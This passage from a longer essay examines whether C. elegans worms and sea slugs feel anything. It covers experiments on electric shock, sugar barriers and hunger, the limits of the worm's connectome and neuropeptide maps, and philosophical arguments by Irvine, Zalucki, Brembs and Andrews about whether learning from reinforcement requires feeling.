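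The effect continued long after the current stopped, so the current was not simply driving the muscles. Tee and colleagues also found that the response requires a calcium channel called EGL-19. Reducing this channel in neurons weakened the response, and restoring the channel only in the muscles of mutant worms did not bring the response back. During a ten-minute shock, the worms slowed down after about five and a half minutes, but they stayed fast for longer when given five shorter shocks with breaks. Fatigue therefore probably doesn't explain the slowing, and the worms may have adapted to the current.

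Worms normally crawl slowly on bacteria and faster on bare ground. Shocked worms moved just as fast when bacteria covered the whole area between the electrodes, and on a striped lawn their speed did not change noticeably as they entered or left the food. Tee and colleagues conclude that the shock has a negative valence strong enough to override the effect of food. They argue that the response shows persistence, scalability, valence and perhaps generalization, so it may be "a form of emotion, possibly akin to fear".

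The evidence is strong for persistence but weaker for the other three features. The evidence for scalability comes mainly from two voltages, and the relation between them is irregular, because a full minute at 75 volts did not increase the worms' speed. The evidence for both valence and generalization is that the worms ignored food. They might have ignored it because the shock was bad, but they might also have been highly aroused or temporarily unable to detect the bacteria properly. The current ran through the whole area and the worms moved in no particular direction, so their speed does not show that they were avoiding anything. A better test of valence would be whether worms learn to avoid a smell that comes before the shock. To test generalization, experimenters could measure whether a recent shock changes the worm's response to a light touch.

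Persistence alone is weak evidence of a good or bad state, because worms have other lasting states. On food, a worm alternates between roaming over long distances and dwelling in a small area. The Picower Institute at MIT describes work by Ni Ji, Steven Flavell and colleagues on the neurons responsible. The neuron NSM detects newly eaten food and releases serotonin, which keeps the worm dwelling. Four other neurons keep it roaming, and they and NSM inhibit each other. When the researchers disabled this mutual inhibition, NSM and the roaming neurons could be active together, and the worm meandered at about half its roaming speed. So a few neurons can maintain a state that lasts for minutes and changes what the worm does next. Scheer and Bargmann (2023), in *Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that worms tend to leave a patch of food while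 roaming and rarely while dwelling. They describe roaming and dwelling as states of high and low arousal, and arousal can be pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

The response to shock is not just roaming, since it does not need serotonin or depend on food. But its link to fear is still a hypothesis. *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues, 2026), a later protocol from the same laboratory, more cautiously presents the method as a way to study persistent behaviour. The 2022 review *Multisensory Integration in Caenorhabditis elegans in Comparison to Mammals* remarks in passing that the worm "lacks cognition and emotion", but the experiments do not establish that either.

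### Crossing a barrier for food

In the wild, a worm may have to pass through something harmful to reach food. Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, recreated this problem on a dish. They drew a ring of concentrated fructose one centimetre across and put ten worms in the middle. Concentrated sugar draws water out of a worm's body and can kill it. Outside the ring they placed two drops of diacetyl, an odour that worms innately associate with food, and after 15 minutes they counted the worms that had crossed. The table shows the results for fructose at 2 M and 3 M (moles per litre). The five-hour figure is as reported in the 2022 review.

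| Barrier | Food odour outside | Time without food | Worms that crossed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 M | No | None | About 30% |
| 2 M | Yes | None | 80% |
| 3 M | Yes | None | Almost none |
| 3 M | Yes | One hour | About 50% |
| 3 M | Yes | Five hours | Almost 80% |

The choice therefore depends on the strength of the barrier, the presence of the odour and the worm's hunger. Ghosh and colleagues traced part of this choice to particular neurons. ASH, a pair of sensory neurons that respond to several kinds of harm, detects the fructose, and another pair, AWA, detects the diacetyl. Through other cells, ASH excites a pair of interneurons called RIM, and AWA inhibits them. When the RIM neurons are active, the worm is more likely to back up and turn.

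RIM also signals back to ASH by releasing tyramine, a neuromodulator related to adrenaline, which reaches ASH without a synapse and makes it more sensitive to fructose. A worm that encounters the barrier therefore becomes more sensitive to it. In the team's computer model, the tyramine has to build up and fade over minutes to keep a well-fed worm inside the ring as the fructose spreads out and weakens.

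Hunger weakens this loop. Mutants that could not make tyramine crossed the 3 M barrier about as often as normal worms that had gone an hour without food. So did mutants without the tyramine receptor TYRA-2, and restoring the receptor in ASH corrected their behaviour. Silencing RIM in well-fed worms increased crossing as much as an hour without food did, and then depriving them of food for an hour did not increase it further. Hungry worms stayed inside the ring like well-fed worms when tyramine was added to the dish. After five hours without food, other pathways that have not yet been identified increased crossing further.

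It is debatable whether this amounts to weighing a harm against a benefit. An hour without food lowers the sensitivity of the neurons that detect the barrier, so a hungry worm may cross because it senses the barrier less, rather than because it judges the food to be worth the harm. Reduced sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation, because worms that had gone an hour without food still stayed inside the ring if there was no odour outside. The signals from the barrier and the odour must therefore compete somewhere, most likely at RIM, which receives opposite signals from the two.

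Some other choices between harm and reward don't depend on RIM, which is evidence against its being a general evaluator. In *Molecular and cellular modulators for multisensory integration in C. elegans*, worms had to choose between staying on food and escaping 2-nonanone, a repellent odour. Worms left the food normally when the researchers silenced RIM and a neighbouring pair of neurons, as did mutants without tyramine. Tyramine did affect the timing in worms with certain other mutations, so it can influence this choice but isn't necessary for it. *Satiety behavior is regulated by ASI/ASH reciprocal antagonism* locates a third kind of weighing, between good and bad food cues, in two types of sensory neuron with opposing effects.

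The electric-shock study also gives reason to doubt that the worm has a general bad state. Tee and colleagues found that mutants unable to make tyramine sped up after a shock much as normal worms did. The response to shock, which is the best candidate for fear in the worm, therefore does not share the main known chemical signal of the best-understood circuit for avoiding danger. The two may still share unidentified neurons. For now, the worm seems to have several local ways of adjusting its behaviour to harm and need, with some influences in common. Hunger affects many of them, and *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* reports that a gut infection can cancel hunger's effect on the worm's decisions. A state of sickness that changed many decisions at once would be closer to a general bad state than anything in the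 barrier experiment alone.

### A slug that turns towards food or away from it

The clearest evidence for a central evaluation in a sea slug comes from *Pleurobranchaea californica*, a predator that also eats its own species. Its prey can fight back, so attacking is risky. Gillette, Huang and colleagues found in *Cost-benefit analysis potential in feeding behavior of a predatory snail* (2000) that a recently fed slug needs a stronger taste of food before it extends its proboscis and bites. A very hungry slug will even attack mildly acidic seawater, which is harmful enough that slugs normally avoid it. A full slug turns away from food, and one in between avoids weak tastes of food but attacks stronger ones.

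This decision persists in a nervous system removed from the animal. In *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision*, Hirayama, Catanho and colleagues (2012) recorded from the nerves that drive feeding movements. With no food present, nervous systems from slugs that had needed only a weak taste to start feeding produced more frequent bursts of activity. Across 25 preparations, burst frequency accounted for somewhat more than half of the variation in the slugs' feeding thresholds. The experimenters then stimulated a nerve from one side of the oral veil, the sense organ at the front of the head. Nervous systems from hungry slugs produced the commands for a turn towards that side, while those from less hungry slugs produced the commands for a turn away.

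When the experimenters made a single feeding neuron fire, the feeding network became active and the slug turned towards the stimulus instead of away. When they silenced the neuron, the slug avoided the stimulus again. Hirayama and colleagues propose that the feeding network's activity combines hunger, taste and memories of past prey, and that the level of this activity determines whether the slug approaches or avoids a stimulus. They have not found the neurons that redirect the turn, so this switching mechanism is hypothetical. However, a computer simulation based on the proposal reproduces the animal's choices.

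Hirayama, Moroz and colleagues (2014), in *Neuromodulatory Control of a Goal-Directed Decision*, found that serotonin lowered feeding thresholds in intact *Pleurobranchaea* and changed many of their turns from avoidance to approach. In some neurons of the feeding network, the amount of serotonin varies more than fourfold with how well fed the slug is. Serotonin makes *Pleurobranchaea* readier to eat, but in *Aplysia* it carries the effect of a harmful shock. It is therefore not in itself a signal for "good" or "bad", and its presence does not show which of the two a slug represents, if either.

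*Pleurobranchaea* comes closer to having a central evaluative state than the worm does in the barrier experiment. In the slug, one variable combines several kinds of information about an object's worth and controls both biting and the direction of turning. It roughly represents how much the slug stands to gain from attacking. But this is a state of appetite for food, and escape is partly separate. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* reports that the neurons that make the slug swim away from danger also inhibit feeding, so escape overrides feeding without both drawing on a shared measure of how well the slug is doing.

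*Aplysia* may not make decisions in the same way, since it grazes on seaweed and seldom has to fight for food. But hunger changes risk-taking in at least one other sea slug, *Berghia*, which eats stinging anemones. *Hunger state modulates the decision of a nudibranch to pursue or evade* reports that hungry *Berghia* endured more stings than well-fed ones. Nobody has tested whether the shrimp extract that frightens a trained *Aplysia* loses its effect as the animal gets hungrier. If it did, the case for a single state that balances danger against need would be much stronger.

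### Why such a state could still be unfelt

Even clear evidence of a central evaluative state would not show whether these animals feel anything. Persistence, scalability and generalization describe what a state does, and valence in this framework means that the state promotes approach or avoidance. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* explicitly defines fear in a similar way, as an internal state that threats cause and that helps the animal deal with them, and sets aside what the state is like for the animal. The trained slug has fear by this definition, whether or not it feels afraid.

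The body can respond broadly to harm that nobody feels. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, the body releases stress hormones, blood sugar rises and the immune system changes. This response is usually larger after a bigger operation and can last for days, but it starts while the patient is unconscious. The comparison with the slug is imperfect because an anaesthetised patient does not choose between escape and food, and someone might hold that a state can be felt only if it guides such choices. That claim about consciousness needs its own argument, as does the use of trade-offs as evidence of sentience.

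The absence of a general state would not rule out feeling either. A pinprick hurts even if it lasts only a second and doesn't change a person's appetite, mood or plans. If a slug's response to a touch turned out to be only a set of separately adjusted reflexes, the slug would lack the kind of lasting bad state that most resembles human fear, but it could still feel a brief, local pain.

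## How well is the wiring known, and does it explain the learning?

Biologists have had a map of the connections in the *C. elegans* nervous system since 1986, but it leaves out much of what the worm uses to learn. This matters because people who argue that a worm is too simple to feel anything often assume that its nervous system is fully known, and the map makes *C. elegans* the best case for that assumption.

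### What the connectome records

The first map came from Sydney Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how the team cut worms into extremely thin slices, photographed thousands of them with an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one slice to the next. They had planned to use a computer, but it had too little memory, so they marked the photographs by hand with coloured pens. The work took 15 years.

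In the resulting paper, John White and colleagues recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections. Many neurons come in pairs or longer series with similar shapes and connections, so the team described the neurons by type. The usual count is 118 types, though Emmons mentions 132 separate maps of neuron types in the manuscript. The team made the whole diagram by joining overlapping series of slices from several worms.

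For some behaviours, the map alone suggested how the circuit works. Certain neurons just under the skin looked like touch sensors. Those in the tail connect to the circuit for crawling forward and those in the head to the circuit for backing up, so a touch at either end would make the worm move away. When researchers killed these neurons with a laser, worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair.

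Other behaviours have been harder to trace. In 2019 Cook and colleagues published fuller maps of both sexes, covering the whole body, including the muscles. But Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, wrote that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour were still incompletely known and that the functions of many neurons were unknown.

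The wiring also differs between individuals. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms, six larvae of different ages and two adults (*Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, 2021). They counted two cells as connected if at least one chemical synapse joined them. About 43 per cent of the connections in an adult were variable, meaning they did not occur in every animal and followed no consistent trend with age. Another 43 per cent were stable from birth, and the remaining 14 per cent changed with age in the same way in every worm.

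Variable connections were mostly weak. They averaged 1.4 synapses each, compared with 6.6 for stable ones, so they held only about 16 per cent of all synapses. Witvliet and colleagues checked whether they had mistaken neighbouring fibres for connected ones and concluded that they had not. Neurons that release neuromodulators varied most in their outputs, and motor neurons varied least.

Connections between interneurons changed little as worms grew up, while the pathways from the senses changed a good deal. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that some of the sensory changes may come from learning. Their worms all grew up with food in standard conditions, without training, so the maps cannot be used to test this.

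### What the connectome leaves out

A synapse on the map shows that one neuron can signal to another, but not whether the signal excites or inhibits the second neuron, or how strongly. Biologists can often guess whether it excites or inhibits from the genes each cell uses, but they can be wrong. For example, AFD, a neuron that senses temperature, connects to the interneuron AIY, and their genes suggest that AFD inhibits AIY by releasing glutamate. But in living worms, activating AFD excites AIY, probably because AFD also releases a neuropeptide.

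Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids that neurons release as signals. They can drift to cells some distance away, so two neurons may communicate without a synapse between them. INS-1, the likely hunger signal in butanone learning, is a neuropeptide. Even where a synapse joins two cells, the wiring diagram does not show which peptides pass between them.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drew up a first map of neuropeptide signals in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They counted two neurons as linked if one uses the gene for a peptide, the other uses the gene for a matching receptor, and fibres from both run through the same bundle. By this rule, 34 per cent of all possible links between neurons exist, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. Only about 5 per cent of the neuron pairs linked by peptides also share a chemical synapse.

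The wiring can be misleading on its own. For example, the two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses, so a map of synapses makes them seem to do almost nothing, but a worm dies without them. The peptide map shows that they exchange signals with much of the nervous system.

The peptide map shows only where signals could pass, because it is based on gene activity and on tests of peptides on receptors outside the worm. Some of its links may never operate in a living animal. The map probably lacks others, because many receptors still have no known partner.

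A wiring diagram also leaves out processes inside cells, and much of the learning described so far depends on them, as when EGL-4 moves into the nucleus of AWC. *Phospholipase Cβ regulates negative associative memory through calcium dependent and independent mechanisms* reports higher calcium levels in worms trained to dislike an odour than in worms given mock training. *Identifying regulators of associative learning using a protein-labelling approach in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a search for proteins involved when worms learn about salt, which found some not previously linked to this kind of learning.

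A worm trained with butanone and hunger and a worm trained with butanone and food could have identical wiring diagrams, because, by Cho and colleagues' account, the difference between them most likely lies in what AWC releases. A rewarded slug whose B51 neuron has become easier to excite could likewise have the same wiring diagram as an unrewarded one. Long-term sensitization in *Aplysia* is different, because the sensory neurons grow new synapses, which a good enough map would show.

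### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Researchers can test how much the wiring explains by activating a neuron and watching which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) did this throughout the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*. They gave every neuron a light-sensitive protein and a second protein that glows when calcium rises, which usually means the cell has become more active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and filmed the rest.

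Measurements from 113 worms covered 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. At least 1,314 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Pairs joined directly by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to pass than pairs further apart in the wiring, so the wiring map carries information about how signals travel.

To see how much information, Randi and colleagues built a computer model from the connectome. They set the strength of each connection from the anatomy and guessed its sign from gene activity, then compared the predicted responses with the real ones. They scored the match with a standard measure:

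R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The model scored below 0, so it did worse than guessing the average every time, which requires no knowledge of the wiring.

To find the cause of the mismatch, the researchers first let the model choose whatever connection signs and strengths best fitted the data, without adding any connections. The match improved but remained poor. They then tested mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release peptides and some other signals outside synapses. The wiring predicted these mutants' responses somewhat better, as expected if part of the mismatch comes from signals that the map omits.

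In 53 pairs of neurons, a response that was reliable in normal worms was absent in the mutants. The neuron RID also affects several sensory neurons it has no direct connection to, and their responses to it were weaker or rarer in the mutants. The peptides seemed to activate neurons directly, within seconds or less, whereas biologists usually think of peptides as slowly changing how neurons respond to other inputs.

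Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared how the two maps group neurons in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*. A statistical method sorted the head neurons into 20 groups by their wiring but only six by their measured signals. The two groupings scored 0.105 for agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means the groupings are identical. The clear exception to this weak agreement was the pharynx, the muscular tube the worm eats with, whose neurons have almost no synapses with the rest of the nervous system.

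The wiring still matters. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, a 2025 news report, describes a preprint in which Matthew Creamer and colleagues, from the same laboratory, trained a model on part of the recorded activity and used it to predict the rest. Signals in the model could travel only along connections in the real connectome. The model predicted responses well, even between neurons with no direct connection, but did poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring or removed the restriction.

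The two results are compatible because the connectome alone does not predict how activity spreads, but it greatly narrows the possibilities once researchers have recordings to estimate the strengths and signs of the connections. Randi and colleagues had also fitted strengths and signs, but their match stayed poor, perhaps because they treated the network as linear and in a steady state. Creamer's model does not establish how much peptides contribute, because it might reproduce a peptide signal by sending it through an indirect chain of synapses that the worm does not use. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that researchers should check the model's pathways against circuits they already understand.

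None of this work measured learning. Randi's worms were untrained and could not move. The method was also not designed to detect changes in a neuron's excitability, the kind of change that reward produces in the slug's B51. The same stimulation sometimes produced different responses in different trials or worms, and the team suspects that past experience is one reason. Researchers could test this by repeating the measurements in trained and untrained worms. In 2025, *Navigation strategies in Caenorhabditis elegans are differentially altered by learning* still described the circuits behind learned navigation as unclear.

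### The slug has no complete map

There is no connectome of *Aplysia*. Biologists have mapped only selected circuits, chiefly those for gill withdrawal and feeding, and even these maps have gaps. For example, some sensory neurons that contribute to gill withdrawal remain unidentified.

The worm's connectome is nearly complete, but it lacks most of the information about whether connections excite or inhibit and how strong they are. The sea slug's circuits are in some ways better known, although only a small part of its wiring has been measured in detail. Experimenters found many of the slug's connections by making one cell fire and recording from another, so they know whether each of these connections excites or inhibits and how strong it is. They can also measure it again after training.

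This affects what research on each animal can show about feeling. In the slug, researchers can say with some confidence that a particular change in a particular cell contributes to learning. But they cannot rule out other important events during a shock or a reward, because they have never recorded from most of the nervous system.

### Can anyone simulate the whole worm?

A working simulation would be the strictest test of whether biologists understand the worm. The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, combined the connectome with models of the worm's muscles, body and surroundings. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) praised it as a large step but concluded that nobody had yet simulated the entire nervous system. They thought the main obstacle was missing data on how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, which no one had measured.

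A simulated worm that crawls correctly would not fill this gap, because many different combinations of neuron properties can produce the same movement, and the model's may differ from the real worm's. BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, connects a simulated brain to a simulated body and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm approaching an attractive source. This is an advance in modelling movement, but it does not show that the model would learn to avoid the source after going hungry there.

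Haspel and colleagues propose to measure the missing properties directly. They would stimulate neurons singly and in combinations while recording all the others, then use machine learning to estimate how each neuron turns inputs into outputs. The worm has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, and they calculate that one automated setup could test about 50,000 worms a year. The finished model should reproduce crawling, feeding, egg-laying and mating, and should respond to any disturbance as a real worm would.

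Their list of minimum requirements omits learning, because it takes too long to fit easily into the experiments they have in mind. They hope the project will eventually explain how the nervous system changes with experience. But even if the project met all their initial requirements, it would produce a worm with fixed responses, which could not habituate to taps or lose interest in butanone.

### Would a complete map settle whether the worm feels anything?

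The present maps show which neurons could influence each other, which helped researchers pick out AIA as a possible source of the hunger signal to AWC. Evidence of what a worm has learned, or where it keeps the memory, comes not from the maps but from experiments that silence, activate or record from cells during and after training.

If a future map included the sign and strength of every connection, every peptide and every chemical reaction, and predicted everything the worm does, it could settle whether the worm learns from the consequences of its own actions. Researchers could run the maze experiment in simulation with a perfect yoked control. They could also search the model for a central evaluative state, which would help answer whether the worm represents things as good or bad.

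The connectome can't settle whether the worm feels anything unless we also know what feeling requires. For example, Witvliet and colleagues found that worms of every age have connections that carry signals back towards the senses. These connections would be relevant if feeling depends on such feedback, but the connectome can't show whether it does.

A complete physical explanation of an animal's behaviour would not show that the animal feels nothing. With a complete map of a human nervous system, we could presumably explain, step by step and without mentioning pain, why someone pulls a hand away from a hot stove, but we wouldn't conclude that the stove didn't hurt.

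The gaps in the maps are not evidence of feeling either. A dense network of peptide signals makes the worm more complicated than its wiring diagram suggests, but complicated chemistry also controls digestion, so it doesn't by itself indicate feeling. The gaps do weaken the argument that we have seen everything in the worm and found it too simple to feel. They don't affect an argument based only on the number of neurons, since the count of 302 is not in doubt. That argument still needs a reason to think that feeling takes more than 302 neurons.

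## Do the worm and the slug show that reinforcement needs no feeling?

The argument from these two animals needs more than evidence that they learn. It also requires that they feel nothing, and it counts against a definition of valence only if valence has to be felt. In full, it runs:

1. *C. elegans* and *Aplysia* learn by reinforcement.
2. They feel nothing.
3. So reinforcement does not suffice for feeling.
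4. Valence is always felt.
5. So reinforcement does not suffice for valence.

Prinz denies that valence is always felt, so he could accept the first three lines and keep his definition. The argument is a problem for Panksepp, who ties reinforcement itself to feeling, and for anyone who defines valence by reinforcement but also thinks it is felt.

There is good evidence that both the worm and the slug learn. But if "reinforcement" means learning from the consequences of an action, only the slug has clearly been shown to do it, because the worm's maze experiment had no yoked control.

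The claim that the worm and the slug feel nothing has no comparable support, and their behaviour cannot provide it. A slug that feels pain and a slug that only detects damage could withdraw from a shock in the same way and learn the same things from it. Someone who shares Panksepp's view can also argue in reverse that the slug feels something, because it learns by reinforcement and reinforcement suffices for feeling. That argument is just as valid. To choose between the two arguments, we need to know whether it is more credible that the slug feels nothing or that reinforcement always brings feeling.

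Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that the slug learns by reinforcement and 90 per cent sure that it feels nothing. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5 + 10 = 15 per cent, so they should be at least 85 per cent sure that reinforcement does not suffice for feeling. But they need an independent reason to think the slug feels nothing. If they think so because it merely learns by reinforcement, they have assumed the conclusion.

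### Treating the worm as unconscious

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine uses the worm in much the same way in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* (2020), though her subject is pain. She points out that a behaviour can track pain in an animal that feels it without showing that the animal can feel pain. For example, laboratories score a rat's pain from the shape of its eyes, cheeks and whiskers. This works if rats feel pain, but the facial changes are close to reflexes, so they would not persuade anyone who doubted that rats feel pain. To show that an animal can feel pain, researchers need a behaviour that nociception alone would not produce.

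Irvine looks for such behaviours by assuming that *C. elegans* is not conscious. If the worm does something that supposedly indicates pain, nociception and simple learning must be enough to produce it, and the indicator is not valid as it stands. She applies this test to 14 criteria that Lynne Sneddon and colleagues published in 2014. The table shows some of the results.

| Proposed sign of pain | What the worm does | Valid, according to Irvine? |
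| --- | --- | --- |
| The body's own chemicals alter responses to harm | Its own opioids weaken its responses | No |
| Harm causes a stress response | Heat and toxic metals alter the signals that control growth and food storage | No |
| Long-term avoidance | Avoids an odour for up to 24 hours after it was paired with acid | Depends on the kind of learning |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Crosses copper to reach an attractive odour | Depends on the kind of decision |
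| Approaching a cue that came as a harm ended | Not found so far | Unclear |
| Choosing food that contains a painkiller | No comparable experiment | Unclear |
| Learning to avoid a place | Follows differences in odour, which needs no sense of place | Yes |

When the answer is "depends", Irvine thinks the behaviour is good evidence only if it involves abilities associated with consciousness in general, such as spatial memory or combining many kinds of information. Goldfish that learned which part of a tank gave them shocks, and remembered for at least a day, meet this standard better than the worm. Hermit crabs judge a new shell by sight and touch and remember the result for up to 40 minutes. Irvine finds this more impressive than their willingness to put up with shocks for a good shell.

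She admits that her starting assumption "may simply be question begging", and that her evidence might instead persuade some readers that the worm is a strong candidate for consciousness. She still finds the assumption reasonable because the worm has so few neurons and, arguably, little centralised processing. She is also open to consciousness being widespread among animals, and wants to improve the tests rather than shorten the list of animals thought to feel pain.

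Her paper therefore can't support the claim that the worm feels nothing, because she assumes it. She briefly gives two reasons for the claim, the worm's small number of neurons and its lack of centralised processing, and these would have to support it by themselves.

Irvine's method also has no rule for when to give up the assumption that the worm is not conscious. The maze result that Gourgou and colleagues published a year after her paper does not show spatial memory, because a slight bias in turning could explain it. But if a better experiment showed that the worm has spatial memory, Irvine would have to either drop her strongest indicator of pain or accept that the worm might be conscious.

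### The circuit for food and octanol

Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, suppose for the sake of argument that worms are sentient and that motivational trade-offs are evidence of it. (This is Deborah Brown, not the Brown of Brown and Birch.) If so, the neurons that produce a trade-off should also produce the feelings behind it, and researchers can find those neurons in the worm.

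The trade-off involves octanol, an odour that worms avoid. A worm on food stops soon after it meets dilute octanol, backs up a little, then moves forward again and keeps feeding. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, then backs up further and turns away to look for food elsewhere. Zalucki and colleagues describe the delay as the worm putting up with the smell in the hope of finding food.

They pieced the circuit together from earlier experiments in which researchers had killed, silenced or activated particular neurons. The ASH neurons detect octanol, as well as the sugar barrier in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues. Worms without ASH ignore dilute octanol. Activating ASH with light makes hungry and feeding worms back away alike, so other neurons must add the effect of hunger. The AWC neurons, which respond to food odours, affect when the worm backs up and how far. ASH and AWC both connect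 to the interneuron AIB, which acts on RIM and AVA, and AVA drives backward crawling. Each of these five neuron types is a left-right pair, so the circuit has ten cells.

Several neuromodulators adjust the worm's response to octanol. When the worm is on food, its NSM neurons release serotonin, which makes it respond sooner. Hungry worms given serotonin behave as if they had food. Dopamine also speeds up the response, while octopamine, which the worm releases when it has no food, counters serotonin.

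The evidence does not support Zalucki and colleagues' claim that the five types of neuron are both necessary and sufficient for the trade-off. By their own account, nobody has tested how the octanol response changes when RIM or AVA is silenced or activated, and worms without RIM can still make long reversals. The serotonin that makes the response depend on food comes from NSM, which is not among the five. The AIB results are also puzzling, because killing AIB made hungry worms respond as fast as feeding ones, while reducing its activity made feeding worms respond as slowly as hungry ones. The circuit is a good outline of the main route from smell to movement, but it probably needs other neurons to produce the full behaviour.

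They then compare the circuit with parts of the mammalian nervous system. In the spinal cord, signals from nerve fibres that detect muscle stretch pass through two successive groups of interneurons before reaching the motor neurons. Some fibres skip the first group, much as ASH skips some of the worm's interneurons. The retina and the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, also have layers of connected neurons. The likeness is loose, because the retina's interneurons have fewer connections with each other than the worm's do, and the visual pathway has more feedback connections than forward ones, while the worm has more forward ones.

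The spinal cord, the retina and the primary visual cortex do not seem to produce experience by themselves. A tetraplegic patient felt the position of their body when researchers stimulated the cortex directly, without input from the spinal cord. Stimulating the optic nerve produces visual sensations without the retina, and stimulating later visual areas produces flashes of light without the primary visual cortex. Monkeys went blind when experimenters removed large parts of the cortex outside the visual areas, even though the regions that first process vision remained. Zalucki and colleagues conclude that trade-offs are not enough evidence of feeling, and that a small, isolated circuit in a worm is very unlikely to be conscious.

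### From a small circuit to a whole worm

That conclusion is about a circuit. The octanol circuit might feel nothing by itself in a worm that feels something, just as a person has feelings although their retina and spinal cord presumably have none. The circuit is also not isolated in the living worm. Chemical signals reach it from outside, and Zalucki and colleagues count about 180 neurons as the worm's brain.

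They could reply that a person has billions of other neurons to supply whatever the retina lacks, while a worm has fewer than 300. This is reasonable, but it depends on what the retina lacks. Zalucki and colleagues say that in humans, higher centres must process the signals further before anything is felt. If every animal needs centres like those to feel, the worm feels nothing, but comparing the circuits doesn't show that every animal does.

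The comparison is also too rough to distinguish felt from unfelt processing. The cortical areas beyond the primary visual cortex also have layers of neurons and plenty of feedback, and the authors themselves say these areas generate visual experience. If a loose resemblance to the primary visual cortex is a reason to think that the worm's circuit feels nothing, the much closer resemblance of these areas should be a reason to think that they don't contribute to experience either.

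Most of the evidence about where in the brain experience arises comes from humans and monkeys, and it may arise differently in other animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Animal Consciousness*, theories such as Bjorn Merker's link conscious experience to midbrain mechanisms that all vertebrates share, so a fish could be conscious without a human-like cortex. These theories don't imply that the worm has the required mechanisms, but they show how much the choice of theory affects which animals count as conscious.

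A simpler problem for the argument about reinforcement is that the response to octanol is not learned. When a worm loses interest in butanone after smelling it while hungry, the learning depends on a signal from the AIA circuit, which is not part of the octanol circuit. Someone could accept everything Zalucki and colleagues say about octanol and still think that the worm feels the hunger that trains it to ignore butanone.

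Their work does weaken one argument for feeling in the worm. If a few neurons and some neuromodulators can explain why hungry worms put up with octanol, the behaviour gives us little reason to think that the worm is comparing a pleasant feeling with an unpleasant one. But such an explanation is not evidence that the worm feels nothing.

### Does a known circuit explain feeling away?

Björn Brembs, who worked on the experiments in which *Aplysia* stimulated its own reward nerve by biting, thinks this kind of explanation could eliminate every behavioural test of sentience. In a commentary on the philosopher Jonathan Birch's criteria for sentience, he discusses the worm that risks drying out to reach food. To someone watching the whole animal, the worm seems to weigh hunger against danger. Brembs writes that someone who knows the circuit sees a single inhibitory synapse, and that this explanation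 discredits the idea that the worm is weighing the two.

He finds the same mismatch in fruit flies. As a fly's courtship goes on, dopamine rises and increasingly suppresses the neurons that detect threats. A fly that keeps courting despite danger therefore seems to have changed the value it gives to the threat, rather than weighed the danger and accepted it. Brembs warns that as biologists work out more circuits, they could define away every behavioural criterion, even though the behaviour stays the same.

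The circuit behind the barrier experiment is more complex than "a single inhibitory synapse", but listing more of its parts would not answer Brembs's worry. If knowing the circuit is enough to rule out feeling, then an animal counts as sentient only until someone studies its neurons closely. The worm would be ruled out first because it is small, transparent and easy to study, which has nothing to do with whether it feels anything.

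Zalucki and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they ask whether a complete circuit explains subjective experience or explains it away, a question they also apply to mammals. In mice, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to hormones from an empty stomach and drives the search for food. Zalucki and colleagues think that such circuits, rather than the feeling of hunger, explain the behaviour, though they add that they do not mean that experience has no function. Any doubt their reasoning casts on hunger in the worm applies equally to hunger in the mouse, so the reasoning cannot show that the worm differs from animals that most people believe can feel.

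A sceptic who attributes feeling to the mouse but not the worm has to say what kind of mechanism feeling requires and show that the worm lacks it.

### Kristin Andrews's three options

Many researchers try to avoid choosing a theory of consciousness by looking for markers, features that go with conscious experience in humans and might indicate it elsewhere. Birch and others developed a widely used list of eight, including nociceptors, brain regions that combine information from several senses, responses to painkillers and motivational trade-offs. A 2021 review for the British government used this approach to assess octopuses and crabs.

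In a 2024 article, which she summarises in *New paper in Mind & Language*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews applies the same method to *C. elegans*. She is confident that the worm has nociceptors, integrating brain regions, sensitivity to painkillers such as morphine, and sophisticated associative learning. Birch and his colleagues doubted that the worm's trade-offs were genuine, because one reflex might be inhibiting another. Andrews doesn't need the trade-offs, because under the review's rules high confidence in three markers is enough for "substantial evidence" of sentience.

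That leaves three options. We can accept that worms are conscious, reject the particular markers that they satisfy, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Irvine takes the second. Andrews replies that the review's method doesn't allow this, because a marker was never supposed to be conclusive, so finding one in an unlikely animal does not disqualify the marker. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, a summary of the article, reports her comparison with large language models. She takes them to be unconscious even though they can hold a conversation, but conversation can still be useful as a marker, as long as we have others as well.

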